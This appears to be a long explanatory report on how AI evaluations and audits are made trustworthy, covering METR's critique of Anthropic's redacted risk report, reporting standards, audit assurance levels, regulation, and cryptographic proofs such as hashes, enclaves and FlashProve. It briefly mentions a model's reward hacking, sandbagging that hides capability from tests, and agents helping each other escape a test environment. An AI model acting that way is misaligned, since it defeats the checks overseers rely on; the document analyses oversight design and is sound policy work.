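METR's comparison of the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report shows the value of letting someone outside the company read the full text. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes the public version's statement that AI had sped up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private report's figures. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

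The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out a possibility that Anthropic had considered plausible. The omission mattered because Anthropic's early-warning threshold also involves a doubling of the pace of progress. Someone who read only the public version could reasonably have concluded that the company was well short of a doubling. ETV Bharat reports that METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

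An evaluator can correct this kind of omission without publishing technical secrets. Here, readers needed only Anthropic's own statement of its uncertainty, which would have done little to help a rival speed up its research.

### Whether Anthropic redacted too much

Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, defended them in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic withheld exactly what was driving the acceleration because the information was commercially sensitive and because publishing it could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the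 right decision but said it was still weighing the arguments.

The safety argument has some merit. If Anthropic had found a much more efficient way to train models, a detailed explanation could help every competitor. Even a statement that a particular shortage was not slowing Anthropic down might help a rival decide where to spend its money. But the argument is stronger for withholding the causes of the acceleration than for withholding its size, because a rival that learns Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before still doesn't know how to do the same.

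Readers also can't easily separate the safety reason for a redaction from the commercial one. A valuable training method is a trade secret that could also help others speed up their AI development, so Anthropic would have wanted to withhold it even if it had no safety concerns. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Investors might have welcomed evidence of rapid progress, but evidence of rising risk could have worried them or led regulators to act. This makes it hard to guess in which direction, if any, Anthropic's interests would have biased the redactions.

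The usual argument for openness comes from *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which appeared six weeks before METR's report. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie. They should not also have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions, and should be able, as far as possible, to read the evidence and reach their own conclusions.

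Cotra gives three reasons for openness. Companies could learn from each other's safety work in enough detail to copy it. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from faster development, could help set safety standards. Readers could tell good evaluators from careless or overly friendly ones. She accepts that trade secrets and limited staff make full openness impossible. Even METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, which she thinks came fairly close to the ideal, described its methods but left out the prompts and code.

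The first of these reasons conflicts with McCandlish's argument when the published details would help others speed up research. If other companies copy a better way to monitor agents, everyone may be safer, but if they copy a better way to automate research, progress may become more dangerous. Cotra's third reason still applies, because readers can't judge how well METR interpreted the key evidence when they can't see most of it. METR says its report does not achieve "evidence transparency".

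Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all. He also thinks METR was implying that it had a stronger case than the one it was allowed to make. That is possible, since METR says some of its most important findings were redacted. But METR also says much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so that evidence might not make the case for a doubling much stronger.

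Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the November report because the work fell outside the embedded scheme. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the embedded team faces only limited redactions, in areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. Under those terms, Anthropic would probably have found it harder to remove evidence about staff numbers or its own use of AI. But those areas are only examples, so Anthropic may be able to redact other kinds of information too. The embedded team's first reports will show more clearly how much Anthropic is willing to let METR publish.

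The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz agrees and says Congress should ask for METR's full report of about 100 pages. Members of Congress could then compare the public conclusions with the evidence, though they would need expert help to interpret it. In November, McCandlish promised that an analysis would be published "in the coming weeks". It could also include evidence that METR had to leave out, but Anthropic would again decide what readers could see.

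## Reporting standards, auditors and regulators

Anthropic could decide how much of METR's evidence readers saw because no rule specified what the report had to contain or who else could read the full version. Evaluators, governments and lawmakers have been working on both problems. Reporting standards list the facts a report should state even when its author must keep other details secret. Audits let a trusted body examine the secret details and publish a conclusion.

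### What every report should state

In May 2026 OpenAI proposed that a report should explain what claim the test supports, what the tasks involve, which system the evaluator tested, how much effort the evaluator allowed, how it drew out the model's performance, and how it checked that the result was valid.

Stating the claim matters because a score from a standard harness with the filters off can be used to compare models, but it can't show the most a model can do or how well its filters work.

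OpenAI also wants evaluators to consider reporting the cost of each success. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average and pays *c*/*p*. At $50 an attempt and a 10% success rate, a successful attack costs $500 on average. Many criminals could afford that, so the success rate alone could be falsely reassuring.

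All six items are "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and OpenAI does not say who decides whether a concern justifies withholding an item. The items also describe only the test, so a report could include all six without naming the evaluator, saying who paid it or mentioning that the developer had a veto.

The AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind September's open letter, had already addressed many of these issues in 2025 with AEF-1, its minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes several of its rules. An evaluator's pay must not depend on the results. Evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and must be free to choose their own measures and criteria for success. Readers should also learn who the evaluator was, what it examined, and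 what limits it faced on access and publication. An evaluator bound by the OpenAI clause that made the terms of its agreement confidential could not disclose those limits without OpenAI's permission.

AEF-1 is less definite about access. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". An evaluator measuring how often a model refuses requests may need only prompts and answers, while one looking for sandbagging probably needs the chain of thought too. The wording covers both cases, but it also lets a developer argue that very little access is sufficient.

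*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1 and that the Forum's founding members include METR, Transluce, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. The evaluators therefore wrote their own terms of work, which unsurprisingly protect their independence. A shared minimum still helps, because a developer that dislikes one evaluator's conditions can't easily find another respected evaluator that will accept weaker ones.

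### What government evaluators recommend

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It covers how to run a test and what to record in much more detail than OpenAI's list. Evaluators should note which company's servers ran the model, whether its safeguards were on, and every change they made to the prompts, with the reason and the effect. They should also keep full logs of the model's answers and, if another model does the scoring, check a sample of its scores against human judgements.

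One of the network's strongest warnings is against adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. A worked example shows why. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 100 questions, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. The best of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.9 standard errors above the true value, so an evaluator who kept the best prompt would report about 59%. (Scores on the same questions aren't fully independent, so the real error would be smaller.)

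The network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and holding back 20–30% for the final test, with a few set aside for first experiments. Testing on held-back questions removes the bias but makes the score less precise. With only 25 questions held back, the standard error rises to 10 points, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 20 points either way. Readers can work out this loss of precision if the report gives the number of held-back questions.

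The network also advises evaluators to check that their early results broadly match the developer's published scores and to investigate large differences, because a provider may be running a faulty version of the model. This advice is sensible, but an evaluator who assumed that every difference was its own mistake could explain away a real blind spot.

The guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of capabilities. It leaves out safeguard tests, expert assessments, uplift studies, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also leaves most of the problems specific to testing agents to other documents, though UK AISI says the network will give agents particular attention next. Many of the most important outside findings, such as the weaknesses in OpenAI's biological safeguards, came from the kinds of work the guidance leaves out.

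### What evaluators can publish

Most of the facts these standards call for reveal little that an attacker or competitor could use. The table combines OpenAI's six items with AEF-1's disclosures about the evaluator.

| Item | Usually safe to publish | Commonly withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the test was meant to show | Little |
| Tasks | Subject, number, difficulty, how experts checked them, invented examples | Questions and answers about weapons or hacking, and questions that future models might train on |
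| System tested | Version, settings, tools, whether safeguards were on | Exact design of the filters |
| Budget | Tokens, attempts, time and cost | Little |
| Elicitation | Type of harness, and whether performance was still rising | Working jailbreaks and fine-tuning data |
| Validity checks | How many runs involved cheating, refusals or signs of test awareness, and how these affected the score | Full transcripts |
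| Evaluator and terms | Name, dates, funding, limits on access and publication | Sometimes the name, often the contract |

The omissions in the last row are the hardest to justify because developers rarely have a security reason to hide who paid for a test. Canada's AI safety institute includes potential conflicts of interest among the things evaluators should disclose at a minimum.

People who agree on the table can still disagree about doubtful cases. When nobody knows whether a detail is dangerous, the Canadian institute leans towards publishing it, while the industry's own proposal for biological tests leans towards keeping it back. That proposal, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, sorts information into three tiers: public, shared among trusted experts, or private. Information moves to a wider tier only when there is high confidence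 that this won't create a hazard, including by drawing attention to a dangerous idea. This caution is easy to defend for pathogen experiments, since nobody can withdraw a published method, but it would be much harder to defend for the number of days an evaluator had for testing.

### The four assurance levels

Even a report that includes everything in the middle column leaves out evidence that readers may need. Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI audits to deal with this. An auditor would examine a company's confidential information, check its claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and accepted good practice. Financial auditors already do something similar with company accounts. The paper has contributors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which could expect work from such a system.

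The paper grades audits from AAL-1 to AAL-4 by assurance level, which is how much confidence the whole audit can support. These levels are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator receives.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What it has to assume | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents, over weeks or a few months | The company's written statements are true | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system |
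| AAL-2, moderate | Part of the models' internals, samples of training logs, records of computing power, decisions and incidents, and interviews with staff, over months | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | In the areas examined, the company probably did what it said |
| AAL-3, high | The internals of all models, training data, major decisions as the company makes them, and internal messages about safety, over years | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Serious safety gaps or large secret training runs are unlikely |
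| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records and the hardware itself, with several separate teams and unannounced inspections | Nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks | Even a determined and well-funded company is probably not deceiving the auditor |

The third column is the most useful for someone reading a favourable report. An AAL-1 auditor who finds nothing wrong has tested the system but has largely taken the company's word about everything else. At AAL-2, the auditor also reruns some of the company's own tests, compares written policies with what staff actually do, and checks that the model it examined is the one the public uses. An AAL-2 audit could catch carelessness or a company that had published only its best results, but it would probably miss a model the company kept out of its records.

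The levels also differ in how much of the company they cover. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can be right about one part of a company and still mislead people about the whole. The public model may be well protected while an internal version has broader permissions and weaker filters. A developer may connect a new tool after the audit, or combine two systems that are safe separately into one that isn't. If a developer guards its public service well but its model weights badly, a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

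METR's work at Anthropic is probably closest to AAL-2. Its embedded team has continuing access and can talk to staff as a colleague would, which resembles AAL-3. But AAL-3 also calls for several accredited auditors who can see inside every model and examine any process, and METR is one organisation with no access to model architecture or customer data. If so, its conclusions would be good evidence against carelessness at Anthropic but weaker evidence against deliberate concealment.

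Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

They did not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 was feasible yet, but gave early 2027 and late 2027 as possible dates if large investments began soon. The main difficulty is knowing that the evidence is complete. An auditor can check the documents a company hands over, but an employee can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model's weights out of a building on a USB stick, and those documents may not record either act. Auditors need technical proof as well as better access to detect such omissions.

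A company may also refuse to show something. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should then assume the worst unless the company gives an adequate reason, citing financial auditing standards as a precedent. If auditors did this consistently, withholding information would count against a developer.

### Who pays and who checks the auditors

A company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one. To make this harder, Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts, public registers of auditors' financial ties, and a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a company it audits. They would bar the lead auditor from owning shares in the company. Other team members could own shares if they disclosed them, because so many experts hold shares in AI developers that a complete ban might leave too few people to do the audits.

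Another safeguard is to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers, all paying the same, would need at least seven clients to stay under 15% and at least ten to stay within 10%. There may not be that many frontier developers, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit might have to be higher. An auditor could also take on other kinds of client, but selling consultancy to the companies it audits would create a new conflict of interest.

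These rules would still leave auditors dependent on their clients for future work. Brundage and colleagues therefore called for progress by the end of 2026 towards paying auditors in ways that avoid this dependence. At AAL-3, they would require the money to come from a source other than the audited company. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund for independent assessors, who would need a track record of attacking AI systems and strong security of their own. METR, which refuses payment, shows that donations can also fund independent assessors on a small scale. But an evaluator the company doesn't pay still needs its permission to return, and a fund would not change that unless the law also guaranteed access.

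Someone also has to check the quality of the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an overseer modelled on the American Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. The overseer would be a private non-profit body working to government-approved standards. It would license auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or revoke their licences for serious failures.

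The overseer could have a different team repeat an audit with the same access, to see whether it reached the same conclusion. This would directly test judgements that readers now have to take on trust, such as METR's reading of the evidence that Anthropic redacted. If the two teams worked separately and agreed, readers would have more reason to believe them.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that current approaches to AI auditing can be "actively harmful" as well as insufficient. One possible harm is false confidence. A customer may give a model more access to private files because it passed an audit. If the audit was shallow, that customer is worse off than with no audit.

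Expertise is probably the hardest thing to supply quickly. A full audit needs people who understand AI evaluation, computer security, company governance and, for some risks, biology or chemistry. Brundage and colleagues expect large professional firms to work with small specialist groups under a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the result. They also propose training academics to do some of the work. Legal risk could keep good auditors away from the most dangerous systems, because a giant company could sue a small auditing organisation if the company's share price fell after an honest report. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow accepted practice.

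### What the law requires

Few governments require outside testing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 90 of 136 provisions provided for self-assessment and only 30 allowed for assessment by an independent third party. Some offered a choice between the two.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and signing the Code of Practice is one way for them to show that they comply. Under the Code, developers must have qualified independent evaluators test these models in addition to testing them internally. A developer can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as a similar one it has already assessed. It can also skip them if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one, so a shortage of evaluators weakens the requirement.

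The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. Under Article 92 of the Act, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if it lacks the information to judge whether the developer is complying or is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

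The depth of that access in practice will depend partly on detailed rules. The Commission published draft rules in March 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's comments on them (2026).

California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use internally. They must also say how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. A developer can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years. The description of what was removed resembles a redaction statement, except that the developer writes it and no outsider has to confirm it.

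A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, about the price of one AAL-2 audit. Vague frameworks are also hard to violate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause in development, and all scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept.

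The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more in practice than its framework promises. They also involve judgement and date from 2025. But they show a problem with auditing a company against its own policy. If the policy says staff will test for new dangers "as appropriate", almost anything complies, and the auditor can truthfully report that the company followed its policy. Fines for breaking a policy may even encourage companies to write vaguer policies. Most of the twelve scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, so such an audit would be particularly weak at exposing blind spots.

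Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A year is a reasonable interval for examining how a company makes decisions or responds to incidents, and Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar. It is far too long for the models themselves, because an audit that relied on a model examined in January could be badly out of date by March. Brundage and colleagues want a new review whenever a company trains or releases an important model, and automatic monitoring of things that change daily, such as filter settings.

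California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct. Another California bill, SB 813, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues warn that granting broad legal protection in return for a shallow audit would make almost everyone else worse off. The protection could make sense if the audits were demanding and it covered only harms that good practice could not have prevented.

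The White House accord, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and, unlike the European rules, has no legal penalties. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It could therefore put an auditor inside companies that American federal law does not require to have one. But a company that dismissed its auditor or ignored the findings would only be breaking a promise, which might damage its public reputation, whereas a developer that refuses the European Commission access to a model can be fined.

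### Box-ticking

A detailed legal standard can also create problems. Companies that know exactly which tests an auditor will run have a reason to train for them, which makes a good score weaker evidence about anything else. Standards bodies often take years to revise a rule, while AI systems can change greatly in months. A checklist written before developers let large groups of agents work together might not cover agents helping each other escape a test environment.

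Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals fixed and let auditors choose and change their methods. They also want auditors to keep some test questions secret and leave time for unplanned exploration. But if every auditor uses its own methods, companies can choose the auditor whose methods suit them, and readers will struggle to compare reports. AISI considers it an open question how flexible report templates should be. A workable compromise would specify the facts every report must state, such as the version, the budget and the limits on access, and leave the tests to the auditor.

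### Audits the public can't read

Brundage and colleagues propose that the full report go to the company's board and senior managers, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a standard summary of what the auditor examined, the assurance level and the conclusions. The company could write its own summary, but the auditor would have to attest that it was fair. An auditor attesting to the fairness of Anthropic's public August risk report could have objected to the statement that AI had "not yet" doubled the pace of research, since Anthropic called a doubling plausible in the private version.

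A short summary can be strong evidence if the company has to publish it whatever the result. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, making publication compulsory cut the chance that a model with a reassuring report had a serious problem from 18% to 8%. A compulsory one-line conclusion would reduce it by the same amount without disclosing any more of the evidence. Its accuracy would still depend on the auditor's skill and independence.

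Compulsory summaries would tell readers less about blind spots. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before the results come out. This is good for safety, but the final summary may then look the same whether the auditor found nothing or found ten serious flaws that the company fixed in time. The summary would show what the auditor contributed only if it also included the counts described earlier, which are how many problems each side found and how many both found.

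Regulators don't fully solve the problem of secrecy either. The Commission can read evidence that the public can't and act on it, but the AI Act requires it to protect trade secrets. If it examines a model and takes no action, outsiders may never learn whether it found the model safe, found the evidence inconclusive, or persuaded the developer to make changes in private.

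## Cryptographic and hardware proof that a test was run

The highest assurance levels call for technical proof because auditors can't easily tell what a company has left out. Cryptography can also prove certain facts about a test to people who will never see the documents, while keeping the questions and the model secret.

Hashes, special hardware and mathematical proofs can provide evidence that a test took place and identify the model tested, but people still have to judge whether the test was good.

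### Sealing a test plan with a hash

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a widely used one, always gives 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. An evaluator can use this to fix a test plan in advance without showing it to anyone:

1. The evaluator writes the plan in one file, with the questions, the correct answers, the scoring rule, the model version and the number of attempts.
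2. A computer generates a long random value, which the evaluator adds to the file.
3. The evaluator computes H(plan + random value), where H is the hash function, and publishes the result in a register that records the date.
4. The evaluator runs the test and reports the score.
5. Later, the evaluator gives the plan and the random value to a regulator or publishes both. Anyone who has them can recompute the hash and compare it with the registered one.

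If the hashes match, the evaluator had this exact plan by the registered date. The hashes won't match if the evaluator dropped 20 awkward questions or moved the pass mark after seeing the results.

Without the random value, someone could guess the plan and check the guess by hashing it. If the plan is a short form that names one of 10 subjects, one of 100 pass marks and one of 365 dates, there are 365,000 possible plans, and a laptop could hash them all in about a second. A random value of 256 bits makes this infeasible, because each plan then has 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes. A file of 500 questions is too long to guess, but without the random value, a developer who suspected that the questions came from a particular benchmark could check by hashing that benchmark.

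If OpenAI had published a hash of its undisclosed biology and chemistry thresholds before the gpt-oss experiments, it could have kept them secret at the time and later shown METR that they hadn't changed. A developer could do the same with its list of known problems.

An evaluator can also hash each question separately, together with its own random value, and later reveal only some of the questions. Someone else has to choose which ones, or the evaluator could reveal only the best. If the answer key were wrong for 50 of 500 questions, a random selection of 20 would include at least one of those 50 about 88% of the time.

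A hash alone doesn't prevent selective publication. An evaluator could hash ten test plans, run all ten tests and reveal only the one with a reassuring result. If each test had a 10% chance of giving a reassuring result by luck, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of the ten did. A public register would let readers see that the other nine results were missing, without revealing what the tests contained, provided that each entry named the model and gave a date by which the evaluator had to report a result or explain its absence.

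The register works only if people can't run the test first and register it afterwards. A developer could prevent this with outside evaluators by giving them access to the model only after they had registered a plan. But the developer's own staff have access all the time, so for internal tests someone would also have to check the company's computing logs. A hash is evidence only that a plan for the test existed, not that the test took place.

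### Running the test in a secure enclave

A secure enclave can provide evidence that a test took place, while hiding the developer's weights from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions from the developer. The enclave is a part of the computer's memory that the processor isolates so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read it. The processor also holds a signing key that its manufacturer vouches for. In remote attestation, the processor uses this key to sign a statement of which program is running in the enclave, and people elsewhere can check the signature. Researchers call a test run this way an attestable audit.

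The developer and the evaluator first agree on a test program and inspect its code. The processor loads the program into a secure enclave and signs its hash. The developer checks that signature, then sends the encrypted weights and their decryption key. The evaluator does the same with the questions. The program runs the model on the questions and scores the answers. The only thing that leaves the enclave is a signed statement containing the score and the hashes of the program, the weights and the questions.

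A score on 500 questions can take only 501 values, so it carries at most about nine bits of information, far too little to reveal a model's weights. Repeated tests with different questions would reveal more, but the agreed program could limit the number of tests.

Readers of the signed statement still have to trust the chip's maker. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation depends on the manufacturer's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. Someone who stole a signing key could sign a score for a test that never took place. Readers also rely on the people who inspected the program. If it has a bug that gives every model 28%, the enclave will still sign that score.

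Enclaves slow a model down only a little. Song cites measurements on an H100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used for AI, where throughput fell by 2.9% with 64 requests running at once and by 15.4% with one. But the method needs particular chips, and Song says it doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone involved still has to be online at the same time. Anthropic has also worked on this kind of hardware, but *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to protect model weights and users' data, not to prove that a test took place.

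A test that releases only a score also prevents anyone from reading the runs. Such a test would have hidden GPT-5.4's reward hacking, for example. The developer and evaluator could agree to release the transcripts to the evaluator. The evaluator would then have what it gets in an ordinary test, plus signed evidence of which model produced the transcripts.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

With a zero-knowledge proof, readers don't have to trust a chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which serves the same purpose as the hash of the test plan, and can later prove that the committed weights produce a particular answer to a particular question without revealing anything else about the weights.

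The checker doesn't have to repeat the whole computation. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, and there is a quick way to check a claimed product. Suppose someone claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where:

*A* = (1 2; 3 4), *B* = (5 6; 7 8), *C* = (19 22; 43 50)

The checker picks a random vector *r*, say (1, 10), and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. Here *Br* is (65, 87), so *A*(*Br*) is (239, 543), and *Cr* is also (239, 543). If the 22 in *C* had been 23, the first number of *Cr* would have been 249, and the mismatch would have exposed the error. For matrices with *n* rows and columns, this check takes roughly *n*² steps, while ordinary multiplication takes roughly *n*³. In arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, a wrong product passes the check with probability at most 1/*p*.

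Modern proof systems use more elaborate random checks and hide the numbers involved. They derive the random choices from a hash of what the developer has already committed to, so the developer can't choose convenient ones.

Most of these systems need exact whole numbers, but ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that floating-point results can change with the software, the number of requests in a batch and the order of the additions. Developers of proof systems therefore convert the model into an integer version and prove statements about that version.

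### Trials so far

Charnock and colleagues mentioned two proof systems from 2024, one by South and colleagues and one by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, as possible ways to give evaluators deeper access without exposing secrets. They thought the Waiwitlikhit system might also allow secure access to training data. In January 2026 they expected that such tools would still need to become more efficient before anyone could rely on them at scale.

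The table draws on Song for the first three systems and on Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) for VerInf. The hardware and amount of text differ, so the times show only the rough scale of progress.

| System | Model | Reported proving speed |
|---|---|---|
| ZKML | GPT-2, 81 million parameters | 3,652 seconds on 128 virtual processors |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds |
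| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds on one A100 |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one RTX PRO 6000 |

Attestable, a start-up, reports 53 to 77 tokens a second on another model, but according to Infobae it hasn't published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable labels its benchmarks as alpha results.

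### What FlashProve proves

Anthropic published FlashProve on 2 November 2026. One use Anthropic suggests is letting outside evaluators confirm that the model they test is the one the public gets. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the developer needs about 39 minutes to commit to a model, and that this commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 to 21 seconds. Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model with vLLM, a common program for this, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

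That is a huge improvement on VerInf, but FlashProve still can't handle many important tests. At 110 tokens a second, proving one of UK AISI's 100-million-token attempts on its cyber ranges would take one GPU about ten and a half days. FlashProve couldn't prove such an attempt anyway, because it handles at most 1,024 tokens of context. It also works only on mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their parameters for each token.

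The proof concerns an integer version of the model that always picks the highest-scoring token. Solberg reports that this token differs from the ordinary 16-bit model's choice at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the differences were independent, a 100-token reply would have about a 0.1% chance (0.932¹⁰⁰) of matching throughout, even at the lower rate. Consistent with this, Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies produced by ordinary floating-point software matched the integer model's choice at every position. A company would therefore have to serve the integer version to use FlashProve's strict check.

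FlashProve also offers a looser check that tolerates some differences. Ticong notes that this check doesn't establish how the text was generated, and whether a reply passes depends on the limits someone has set. By default, a proof covers only one token of the reply. An optional setting covers every token, but according to Solberg, FlashProve would still accept a reply that someone had cut short.

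Anyone relying on such a proof must also trust the software. Anthropic's team wrote a machine-checked proof of the protocol's security, along with a slow verifier that the proof covers. It doesn't cover the fast verifier, though the two verifiers gave the same result on every test. The team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all match. The program that produces the proofs has no formal guarantee either. A bug in that program can't make a sound verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak the model's weights. Anthropic also warns that the time taken to produce a proof might reveal something about the weights.

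Anthropic has announced no plan to use FlashProve in its commercial Claude services, and it labels the code as an unmaintained research artefact.

### Two other designs and a cheaper check

Solberg's Sable covers whole replies, including any random choice of tokens, and contexts of up to 16,384 tokens. Proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model, and one for a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents. But about 20,000 proofs would reveal the model's weights, so Solberg intends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

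Sable's results also show how much an integer version can differ from the original. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, Qwen2.5-32B scored 83.2% in its original form and 81.8% as an integer model. Qwen3-32B's behaviour changed more visibly. On 1,319 mathematics problems, its integer version began 527 answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. A change like this matters in tests for dangerous behaviour, because the result might not carry over to the version in use.

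Song's FlashProve-Next, which has no connection with Anthropic, avoids the conversion by checking random pieces of the ordinary floating-point computation and allowing for rounding. At its default settings, a company can skip just under half of the computation in any category and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch cruder cheating, such as sending the whole request to a smaller model, and stricter ones require more computation. The trial of complete replies at one of the system's intended security settings used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

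All these methods take a lot of computation because the checker can't see the weights. If a trusted evaluator can use the weights, it can rerun part of the test and compare the results. Song describes one such method, TOPLOC, which stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and needs a single pass through the model to check them. An evaluator working on the developer's servers could probably use it, but the public would have to trust the evaluator's report of the result.

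### A secret test of 500 questions

Suppose an evaluator has 500 secret multiple-choice questions, with four options each, meant to show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The evaluator registers a hash of the questions, the answers, the scoring rule and a random value. The developer publishes a commitment to its model before seeing any questions, because otherwise it could train a version of the model to fail the test and commit to that version.

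The developer then runs the model on the questions with FlashProve, which by default checks one token, enough for a one-letter answer. If every question fills the 1,024 tokens, one H100 takes about 80 minutes to produce 9.4 GB of proofs, and checking them one at a time takes about 2.4 hours. The model gets 140 questions right, or 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

FlashProve hides the weights but not the questions, because anyone checking a proof needs the question and the answer. The developer has also seen the questions, so it could train later models on them. A regulator who receives the test can check everything, while the public has to trust the regulator. In principle, a more elaborate proof could hide the questions too and show only that the committed model scored 140 on the committed test. A reader with such a proof would know that:

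- the evaluator had fixed the questions, answers and scoring rule by the registered date
- the integer version of the committed model produced all 500 answers
- the scoring rule gives 140 for those answers.

If the 500 questions came from an undergraduate microbiology exam, the hash would still be 64 characters long and the proof would still be valid. The same would be true if the test asked one question 500 times. So a reader can't tell from any of this evidence whether the test covered the right risk. Someone with the right expertise has to read the questions, or at least a random selection of them.

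The score may also understate the model's ability, because of sandbagging or weak elicitation. The proofs would still be valid, since they show only that the model gave those answers.

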